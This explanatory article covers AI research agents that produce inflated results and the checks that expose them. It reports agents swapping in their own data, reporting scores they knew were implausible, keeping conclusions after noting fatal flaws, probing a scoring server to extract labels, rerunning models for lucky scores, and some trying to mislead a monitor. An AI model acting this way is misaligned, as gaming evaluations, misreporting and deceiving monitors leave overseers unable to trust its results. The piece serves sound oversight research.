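The cleanest test uses a task on which some scores are impossible. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built such a task for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan a study, run the experiments and write the paper. A model must accept or reject a row of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers invented the task so that no language model could have seen it in training.

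They then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of them. The researchers gave the systems these figures as the best known results. A score well above them would mean that the model had access to the test labels or the system had tested it on something else.

Each system ran 20 times. Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, 20 to 30 points above the ceiling. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had looked at the test labels. In these four runs, The AI Scientist v2 had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it generated. Generated data would have no flipped labels, which would explain the perfect scores. The system had information showing that it had apparently beaten the best known result by at least 20 points, but it reported the scores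 anyway, and some of the finished papers did not mention the substitution.

Agent Laboratory made the same kind of substitution with less visible effects. One run used only part of the data and scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%. If that part had 1,000 test examples, a model that applied the rule correctly would score 71% or more by chance about a quarter of the time. Another run created its own dataset to save time and reported 66%. That score is below the ceiling, so looking for implausible results could not have revealed the problem.

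### A preference for high test scores

Both systems try several experiments and then choose one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues tested what determines this choice. They took 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate that did worst in training and validation now had the best test score. The table shows how often each system chose the highest- and lowest-ranked candidates, in 200 trials per condition.

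| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If a model does badly on its training data and very well on new data, a careful researcher would suspect that someone had mixed up the files. The AI Scientist v2 chose a candidate with this pattern about half the time. A simple keep-or-revert loop would make the same mistake, but it receives only one score, whereas this system had all three.

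The other two faults, in the choice of datasets and metrics, were milder. When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best published score for each of 20 datasets, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when it was not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Neither system seemed to choose metrics to make its results look better, though The AI Scientist v2 often replaced the metrics it was given. An easy dataset can make a new method look good even when the code has no bug, so searching the code for errors would not explain the score.

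Luo and colleagues also tested whether another language model could catch these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They had to plant the leaks themselves by changing the code so that the training data included the test data. When the model saw only the finished paper, it was right about leakage 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. When it also saw the traces and code, it was right 80% of the time.

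That is a large improvement, but the 80% depends on half of the projects having a leak. The detector flagged 83% of the leaky projects and 22% of the clean ones. If only 5% of projects had a leak, about one in six flags would be correct. The detector could still help an overseer choose which runs to read first. It might do worse on natural leaks, since few are as blatant as a training set that contains the whole test set.

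### Hospital data recorded too late

The systems in those experiments rarely had a reason to use leaked information. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one. The agents had to predict which hospital patients would die, and the inputs they could choose included facts recorded too late to be useful, such as the length of the patient's stay. These inputs improve the validation score, so an agent optimizing only for that score has an incentive to use them.

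On records of 430,731 admissions to one hospital, the leaking inputs raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUC by only 0.07. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many of the patients the model ranks as high-risk really die. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

The two metrics can diverge like this when the outcome is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die. With an AUC of 0.90, a patient who died ranks below 980 of the 9,800 survivors on average. With an AUC of 0.97, that number falls to 294. A doctor checking patients from highest predicted risk down would see far fewer false alarms, so the AUPRC can rise steeply while the AUC gains only 0.07.

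The agents' task was to maximise the AUC. A rise of 0.07 would please most researchers without alarming them, so an overseer who watched only that metric could easily miss the leak. The AUPRC is a better metric, but optimising it instead doesn't remove the incentive to use leaking inputs. Bao and colleagues tested both metrics with a simple program that adds inputs one at a time, choosing whichever helps most. It picked every leaking input in all ten runs with either metric.

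Instructions strongly affected the language-model agents. The agents worked on artificial patient records with known leaks, and the table shows how many of ten runs used a leaking input.

| Instructions to the agent | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the AUC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also predict at admission, using nothing recorded later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
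| Also expect an audit for leaks | 5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The result in the first row is less bad than it looks, because the instructions did not state when the hospital would use the prediction, and whether an input leaks depends on that. Still, the length of a patient's stay is unknown until it ends, and a human modeller would probably have asked about the timing. In a separate chat test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking inputs even without the rule.

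Both newer models followed the rule every time, whereas DeepSeek V3 ignored it in nine of ten runs. But ten runs without leakage are consistent with a true leakage rate of up to about 31%. Bao and colleagues don't attribute the difference to better models, because the software around the models had also changed.

The names of the inputs may also matter. In a small test with no rule, an agent based on an older Qwen model used a leaking input in three of five runs when the inputs had their ordinary names, and in all five usable runs when the researchers gave the inputs meaningless or misleading names. Perhaps the model sometimes recognised the name "length of stay" as a sign of a problem, a clue that an agent working with badly labelled data would not have.

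A code-writing agent reached an AUPRC of 0.28 on records from 12 Chinese hospitals, but the score fell to 0.14 without the leaking inputs. Half of the original score therefore came from leakage, although 0.28 out of a maximum of 1 doesn't look too good to be true.

### Flaws that agents noticed and reported anyway

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents that ignore a warning have often noticed it. The researchers turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight combinations of language model and agent software. Every agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review its own work. Another AI agent, calibrated against human experts, examined the traces, code and data from all 800 runs.

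In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. In one of these, the agent compared a simple, easily interpreted model with a neural network baseline for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs. The simple model did 22.4% better, but the network explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%. It wrote in its review that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the main finding "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the report's abstract with the 22.4% improvement.

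The clue was the baseline's score rather than the size of the gain, because a 22.4% improvement is believable. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the winning model explained only about 44% of the variation, less than the agent expected of a properly trained network. Retraining the network would have settled the matter, and Fei and colleagues estimate that the fix needed one line of code.

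In another run, the agent's near-zero error should itself have raised suspicion. The agent had to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. The task's documentation mentioned the exact solution to one of these equations, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. It had checked the formula carefully and explained openly what it was doing. The answer was correct, but the agent hadn't learned it from the data as the task intended.

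A third agent had to search for a good way to correct errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. The agent had probably found that answer by searching in an earlier session, so the score may have been a fair measure of the answer's quality, but nobody could tell from the score that the submitted program had computed nothing.

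Fei and colleagues also found circular validation or similar shortcuts in 69% of the runs. For example, an agent that generates artificial data with an effect built in will then find that effect, often at a believable size. If the result also matches a published figure, the agent may take the match as confirmation, even though the way it generated the data made that result almost inevitable.

These percentages are rough. On 50 runs that human experts also examined, the judging agent found about 81% of the failures the experts had recorded, and about 85% of the failures it reported were correct. Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of failures that includes the 82.5% figure, because identifying them takes more judgement. The compulsory review probably also prompted agents to write down problems they would otherwise have left out, so fewer reported problems without it would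 not necessarily mean fewer flaws.

Scientists found a similar share of faulty work when they examined complete papers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-written papers for a project called "Into the Unknown". According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), they found integrity defects in 114 of them (84%), and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set. Only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review. An integrity defect need not be a false gain, so the 84% does not measure how often agents report them.

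### When something prompts the agent to look

Some developers have added a second agent to make checks that the first one skips. In *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervises a weaker model that enters old Kaggle contests. The supervisor checks the agent's claims against its code and output files, looks for information leaking into the validation data, and can recompute a validation score from the saved predictions.

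Supervision as a whole raised the agent's average position on the easier contests from about the 61st percentile to the 69th. That improvement doesn't show how useful this one criterion was, because Naik and colleagues also checked many other things, including whether the agent had tried enough kinds of model. The 20% threshold is also high. If it refers to the score itself, no improvement on an AUC of 0.85 could trigger it, because a 20% rise would take the score above 1. The leaks in the hospital data would not have triggered it on AUC either.

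A written prediction can make a suspicious result easier to recognise. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) quotes a review of a new benchmark whose specification predicted that simple baselines would score below 0.6, but they scored close to 1. The review traced this to supposedly neutral evidence files that gave away the answers. One table, for example, came with a note that it omitted two models a reviewer had requested, when spotting such omissions was part of the test. Two tasks in a benchmark were also well-known programming bugs that the models had probably memorised. Without the prediction, the high scores might have passed for evidence that the models were good.

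Other developers restrict what the agent can access. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes pilot runs in which agents working on ordinary research code found ways to game the evaluation. The researchers then blocked the agents' access to the test data and had a separate agent compute the scores. They also compared an auditing agent's verdicts with human judgement, then used that agent to inspect every trace for gaming.

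### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An April 2026 experiment by Anthropic is a harder case because the agents cheated repeatedly, yet much of their enormous gain seems real. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model with a weak model as its teacher. The problem interests safety researchers because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

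The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

*gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)*

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a chat preference dataset, where a model predicts which of two answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000. In the invented example, the humans' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

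A score of 0.97 is almost at the ceiling, so, as with AlphaFold 2, it was reasonable to ask whether the agents had access to the answers. The researchers had removed the labels from the agents' computers, and the agents could only send predictions to a remote server and receive a score. They could do so as often as they liked, however, and they found several exploits that none of the researchers had predicted:

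- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and read off whether it worked. They also worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were usually right.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
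- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score. If it rose, the new label was correct.

The agents used the last exploit on the five examples they were least sure of. If the test had 1,000 examples and the gap was 20 points, as in the invented example, five labels obtained this way would add at most 0.025 to the fraction of the gap recovered, which nobody would notice beside a rise of 0.74. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

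Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits. Several of the exploits worked only on mathematics or programming, and the researchers had used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to game. Quite different methods also scored well on the chat data (0.62, 0.68, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.93), so a single bug in one agent's code is unlikely to explain the high scores. These results are weaker evidence against a fault in the scoring, because the same server scored every method.

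Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 probably includes some luck. They therefore tested the two best methods on the mathematics and programming data, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The table shows how much of the gap the methods recovered.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Programming |
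|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best | Slightly lower | 0.75 | Below zero |

Anthropic points out that the best method's score of 0.47 on programming was still double the human baseline, so the method clearly wasn't just exploiting a quirk of the chat data. The second-best method relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for programming, and it made results there worse.

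New datasets were a better test than new examples from a harder source. The researchers already had test examples from harder sources, but the exploits for mathematics and programming worked on those too. If the most common answer is usually right in one collection of mathematics problems, it may well be right in another.

The gain did not carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it added 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have worked. They suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one way to extract them.

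The gain was apparently real for these small models, and an overseer who rejected the 0.97 as too good to be true would have discarded a method that also worked on mathematics. But the method did not produce a similar gain in production, and a search for bugs could not have shown how far the gain extends to other models.

### The August 2026 follow-up

In August, Anthropic published a second experiment with stricter scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to behave better in ten respects, such as resisting deception or flattery. For each one, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks.

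This time, the agent submitted a trained model and a separate program tested it, so the agent could no longer work out labels by changing its predictions one by one. The agent never saw any test examples. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden, and a monitor had to approve the code before training. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

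The best methods closed from 26% (flattery) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Each reported score is the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. If repeated measurements of one method varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, luck would add about 8 points to the top score among 150 equally good methods. Luck could therefore account for a large part of the 26% result but only a small part of the 96% one.

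After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the traces of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Rerunning an experiment is normally good practice and becomes cheating only when the agent keeps the best score instead of the average. In ten cases the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about what it was doing. Some cases fall into more than one group.

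Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. Looking for implausibly high scores would therefore have found almost none of the cheating. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

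Chen and colleagues also experimented on a production model again. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The disappointing trial in April required a method found on small models to work on a large one. Sonnet 5 searched on the large model directly, so its result doesn't reverse the earlier one.

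The winning data had only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. A ratio that large is a reason to check the baseline. Sonnet 5 worked on ten failures and chose its data using the same automated audit that produced the final score, while production training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour. The early model had also already received some alignment training. The 65% may well be sound, but the efficiency ratio compares two procedures with different tasks.

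## Checks that separate real gains from false ones

An overseer who doubts a large gain can usually learn a lot from checks that need few resources before running more demanding ones. The table lists eleven checks, roughly from least to most demanding. The first three need no new training, the next five need extra training runs, and the last three need new data, new code or much more computing power.

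| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates across splits | Test examples copied into the training data | Inputs that give away the answer |
| Change the order of evaluation | Old answers left in memory, unfair timing | Leaks in the data |
| Score with independent code | Faults or tampering in the scoring code | Predictions based on leaked answers |
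| Rerun with new seeds | A lucky run | Any error that affects every run |
| Rerun the baseline in the same harness | A weak or badly measured baseline | A leak that only the new version exploits |
| Undo the change piece by piece | A gain credited to the wrong edit | Faults in code that the agent did not change |
| Shuffle the labels | Test labels used in preparing the data | Inputs that give away the answer |
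| Remove inputs that should matter | Shortcuts and memorised answers | Leaks in the removed inputs |
| Test on data created after the model | Contamination, overfitting to the old test | A leak that recurs in the new data |
| Reimplement from the description | Bugs and tricks in one program | Faults in data that both programs use |
| Try a larger scale | Gains limited to small models | Leaks that help large models too |

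### Checks without new training

A program can find exact duplicates by comparing the test examples with the training examples. Near-copies are harder to find because someone has to decide how similar two examples may be. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a controlled comparison of leaks, duplicates raised the AUC by 4.82 points out of 100 on the dataset where they mattered most. A few duplicates therefore don't necessarily explain a large gain. To find out whether they do, the overseer has to remove them and measure the gain again.

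*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that runs this search and also flags any single input that predicts the outcome with a score of at least 0.90. This second check can miss a leak spread over many weak inputs, as in the earlier example with 50 people and 5,000 random measurements.

Changing the order of evaluation exposes faults that depend on what ran just before, such as the leftover answer in memory that let one of Sakana's kernels pass. If the harness runs the new kernel first, or overwrites the memory in between, the kernel has no leftover answer to reuse. For timing, the harness can alternate between the baseline and the new version, so that any slowdown as the chip heats up affects both.

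The overseer can first compare the scoring code with an untouched copy. The audit procedure in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, treats any change to the grading script as a critical violation. It also checks for hard-coded numbers that match the reported scores and for test sets that have shrunk.

This comparison can't reveal a fault that was in the original script. To find one, someone has to save the model's predictions and score them with a new program written from the task description. If the two scores differ, at least one program is wrong. If the scores agree, the arithmetic is probably right, but the predictions may still depend on leaked answers.

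### Checks that need more training runs

When rerunning an experiment with new seeds, the overseer should leave the original run out of the average, because the agent reported it for its high score. Suppose seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the reported gain is 0.8. With three new runs of each version, seed noise alone gives the difference between the averages a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. If the gain is still close to 0.8, seed noise is an unlikely explanation.

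Rerunning the baseline is more informative when both versions use the same data splits, because an easy test set then raises both scores. Korkmaz compared a leaky and a corrected program for analysing gene activity on 20 shared splits. Their average AUCs were 0.791 and 0.611. If the corrections made no difference, each program would score higher about half the time, and the chance of the leaky one scoring higher all 20 times would be about one in a million. The software does not calculate a significance level when the two programs use different splits, because the splits could explain the difference in scores.

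Undoing the edits one at a time shows which one produced the gain. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, an agent that changes its method, data and settings at once has not tested its explanation of the result.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) applies this to a dataset on customers who leave a telephone company. Earlier studies with very high scores had added artificial examples and rescaled the inputs before splitting the data. The correct program splits the data first. A third version rescales before the split but adds the artificial examples after it, and this mistake alone had only a small effect. Most of the inflation must therefore come from adding the artificial examples before the split, as in the studies of premature birth.

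If two edits leak the same information, undoing only one of them may leave the score unchanged. An overseer can avoid this by undoing all the edits and then restoring them one at a time.

### Shuffling the labels

If the overseer randomly shuffles the labels among the examples, there is nothing left to learn, and a sound experiment should score no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.5). Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied this test as a way to check whether a classifier has found real structure in its data. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, recommends it when a score is higher than expected.

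For the 50 people with random measurements, the test exposes the leak. If the analyst shuffles the labels and again selects the measurements using everyone's labels, the error rate will still be about 3%, even though the labels are now meaningless. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) stresses that the analyst has to repeat the entire analysis after shuffling, including preprocessing and feature selection. Shuffling the labels only after selecting the measurements removes the leak that the test is meant to detect.

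A faster version keeps the model's original predictions and compares them with shuffled labels. It shows only whether the original score was better than chance. A leaky model and a good one will both pass, so this version is of little use for judging a gain that looks too large.

Even the full test misses many leaks. In the flight data, the actual departure time no longer matches the labels after shuffling, so the score falls to chance and the experiment appears sound. The same happens if a language model has memorised the test answers, because the memorised answers won't match a shuffled answer key.

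How the overseer shuffles also matters. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) examined data from a Parkinson's disease study in which each participant contributed many records. If researchers split the records at random, the same people appear in both the training and test data, and a model can score well by recognising the person instead of the disease.

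Shuffling labels record by record hides this leak. One person's records then have conflicting labels, so recognising the person doesn't help and the score falls to chance. Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead gave each person one random label for all their records. A model that recognises people can then still score well, which reveals the leak. Their method also helps to settle a dispute about why scores fall when researchers keep each person's records together. Critics had argued that the models become worse, not that a leak has gone, but a score that stays high after shuffling by person shows that there was a leak.

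Shuffling the labels once isn't enough, because luck can produce a high score on a small dataset. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), the scores with shuffled labels averaged about 0.5, but the highest in one dataset was 0.908. A better method is to shuffle the labels several hundred times and count how often the score reaches the one obtained with the real labels. In another dataset, none of 201 shuffles did, which gives a *p*-value of 1 in 202, or about 0.005.

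In the same study, choosing the model again after each shuffle raised the average score by 0.044, an effect of the winner's curse. For an agent that has tried hundreds of changes, a full test would therefore repeat the whole search on shuffled labels, which could take as much computation as the original research.

### Removing inputs that should matter

One check is to remove the information a model should need and see whether it still succeeds. A model that diagnoses disease from X-rays should fail without them. If it doesn't, it must be using something else, such as patient numbers. The incomplete mathematics problems that Qwen could still answer were a test of this kind. Removing the weak teacher's labels would also have caught the agents in Anthropic's experiment that ignored the teacher, because their scores would not have changed.

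An unchanged score after removing an input isn't always suspicious, because inputs can overlap. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* includes a version without each customer's total charges, to test whether they add anything to the monthly charge and the length of the contract. Those two inputs largely determine the total, so removing it may make little difference.

A fall in the score is also ambiguous. If the overseer removed the departure time from the flight data, the score would fall whether that input was useful or a leak. To tell which, someone would have to know when the airline recorded it.

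### New data

An answer that doesn't exist yet can't be leaked, so a protein whose structure was still unsolved was a good test of AlphaFold 2. The test data must be newer than every model in the program, including any existing language model the agent built on, and a model with web search must not be able to look up the answers.

Predictions are best recorded before the outcomes are known. A model that predicts flight delays, for example, then can't use the actual departure time, because the flight hasn't left yet. If the overseer instead tests the model on last month's completed records, the departure times are already filled in and the leak goes undetected.

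*Model validation in machine learning* explains that once a result affects a later choice, the data behind it have become part of development, so they lose their value as new data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this rule in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full paper on Anthropic's August experiment. They used scores on a hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to put through final tests, so they no longer counted that benchmark as the test. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a program that simulates difficult conversations, and almost all of the improvements remained.

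It is hard to guess which gains will hold up. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes an experiment on recordings of Quran recitation in which the researchers predicted in writing that the solution from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would not work on new data. But when tested, its core algorithm transferred best. An overseer who relied on that prediction instead of running the test would have discarded the best result.

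### New code and larger scale

In a reimplementation, someone who has not seen the agent's program writes a new one from a description of the idea. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a gain remains after reimplementation. A language model wrote many separate programs for each of several ideas, such as stopping training early. For each task, the researchers selected the idea with the best average result and kept its highest-scoring program. They compared that program with twelve new implementations of the same idea, using different test data.

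| How the model worked | Gain of the selected program | Average gain of new implementations |
|---|---|---|
| With a fixed number of steps | 0.48 points | 0.10 points |
| As a freer agent | 0.80 points | 0.35 points |

More than half of the average gain therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea as described. But a few tasks accounted for most of this difference, and on the median task it was only about 0.03 points.

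The selected programs' gains may be real, since they appeared on different test data. A program may contain a useful detail that the description leaves out. Someone who only wants a better model can keep the program, but publishing the idea or building on it requires the second column.

The description also has to be complete. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing the result. A monitoring model rejected the method if the paper left out an important detail or didn't match the code. Writing the paper first also prevented the agent from changing its explanation to fit the score.

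A larger trial is often the most expensive check. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. *Hill-climbing*, the repeated search for a higher score, didn't produce improvements this general when the agents used only one benchmark.

Real gains can shrink or reverse with a stronger model or a larger dataset. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) improved the software around an agent while using Gemini 3 Flash, then tried it with two stronger models. Most of the gains transferred, but with Claude Fable 5, the improvement on MLE-bench was within one standard error. Stronger models may benefit less from the same software. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes design choices that helped on small image datasets but not on a much larger one. A failure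 to transfer limits where a gain applies, but doesn't show that the original measurement was wrong.

### Giving an agent data with nothing to find

The same approach can test the agent as well as the experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 11 datasets to GPT-5.2-Codex, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank applicant's gender affects mortgage approval. The agent analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

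To create data with a known answer, the researchers shuffled every column separately. This destroys all the relationships in the data, so the agent should not say yes. They also made five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, with or without the shuffling:

- They added irrelevant columns.
- They replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1".
- They swapped the column names around.
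- They told the agent that the answer was probably yes.
- They told the agent that the answer was probably no.

With 20 runs for each change, every dataset had 100 runs on real data and 100 on shuffled data. A "yes" required the average answer on the real data to be significantly above 50 and the two sets of answers to overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. The table shows four of the datasets.

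| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 |

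Five datasets passed both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was poorly supported in the other six. In five of those, the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side, so they weren't false discoveries. The sixth, the school data, had an average above 50 but too much overlap. However, a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets, and most users would run the agent only once.

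When the agent found a relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking an agent how reliable the answer was didn't help much. On shuffled data, its estimates of how often a repeat would give a more positive answer correlated at only 0.18 with the real frequency.

For eight datasets, five to ten runs usually gave the same verdict as 100. The school and mortgage questions needed 50 or more, so the method takes the most runs where it is most needed. The threshold of 0.2 is a judgment call, and the school data missed it by only 0.08. The researchers also used one main agent and well-known datasets that it may have seen in training. Shuffling every column separately also removes the relationships between inputs, which may make the data obviously artificial.

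Comparing the real data with data that contains no relationship at all may also be too easy a test. When Rewolinski and colleagues used data with a weak relationship instead, explaining 1% of the variation, the mortgage question and one about football referees no longer passed. The overseer could similarly test whether the agent can distinguish a claimed 10% improvement from a 1% improvement, as well as from none.

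### Trying to refute the result

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. They contrast data analysis with programming, where each test can rule out a faulty program. An agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset mostly finds more explanations that fit, and only a new experiment can rule most of them out.

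One proposal is that scientists publish each claim made with an agent's help together with the best attempts to refute it. Researchers used to have the excuse that such attempts took too long, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce the objections just as easily. Reviewers could also use agents to attack a paper's main claim.

As a demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both succeeded. The first agent estimated that 10 extra units of vitamin D were associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 27. The second found an effect close to zero.

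The results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its estimate per single unit. Converted to 10 units, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The instructions also required the first agent to adjust for income, education and smoking, among other things, and the second to adjust for little more than age and sex. The demonstration shows that a user can easily steer an agent, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would mislead itself.

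Fa and Culjak acknowledge that the proposal also has a limit. A system called POPPER already designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis, but it works only with stored data. If the data are biased, every test may share the bias. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments as well, and expect automated laboratories to make this practical.

Machine-learning agents are better placed because they can train another model whenever they have the computing power. But many of their checks that need little compute also reuse one dataset, so the same limit applies. Fa and Culjak also don't test whether their standard would reduce the number of false claims. An agent with an incentive to publish could choose weak objections and report that the claim survived them all.

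### Combining the results

The overseer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a passed check should lower the estimated chance of an error. Suppose that chance is 94%, or odds of about 14.5 to 1, as for the 4-point gain in the earlier worked example. The overseer then tests the new version on fresh data. Suppose a real gain passes this test 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time.

*new odds of error = 14.5 × (0.05 ÷ 0.90) = 0.81*

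After the gain passes the test, the chance of an error falls to about 45%. If it had failed, the odds of an error would have risen to 14.5 × (0.95 ÷ 0.10), or about 138 to 1, which is a chance of over 99%.

Next, someone reimplements the idea. Suppose real gains survive this 85% of the time and false ones 10% of the time.

*new odds of error = 0.81 × (0.10 ÷ 0.85) = 0.095*

Before the two good checks, the result was almost certainly false, but the chance that it is false is now about 9%.

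The second step is valid only if 10% is the pass rate for false gains *that have already survived fresh data*, which are likely to be the hardest errors to find. Suppose the fresh flight records still contain the actual departure time. The false gain then passes the first check, and it also passes the second if the new program reads the same column. If such false gains pass the second check as often as real ones, the second ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.85, or 1, and the chance of an error stays at 45%. If they pass it 50% of the time, the chance of an error falls only to about 32%.

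Testing the same program on a second part of the data does not give independent evidence about the idea behind it, because both results depend on how the idea was coded. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, programs that beat other implementations of the same idea on one part of the data tended to beat them on another part too, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68.

Separate agents aren't necessarily independent. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reports that in one run, an agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Even without such access, two copies of one language model may misread the task in the same way. A reimplementation by a different model or a person, using separately collected data, is stronger evidence that a gain is real.

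A check that could not have failed has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing it should not change our confidence that a gain is real. In Ning and colleagues' study, between 69% and 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. If the seed doesn't affect a program's result, three matching scores provide no more evidence than one.

An overseer can test whether a check catches errors by planting a known one. Korkmaz did this with 9,000 simulated datasets, using the fast version of label shuffling. When the data contained no real relationship, the check flagged 92% to 100% of the datasets with three kinds of planted leak, and at most about one in ten of the clean ones. When there was a real relationship, it often flagged the clean datasets too. The overseer can therefore use planted errors to estimate how often false gains pass, but also needs gains known to be real to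 estimate how often real ones pass.

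## Who should check, and when to accept or reject a result

Checks use computing time that the agent could spend on new experiments, so an overseer can't run all of them on every result. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on costs as well as on the chance of an error:

*check if: chance of an error × cost of accepting a false gain > cost of the check*

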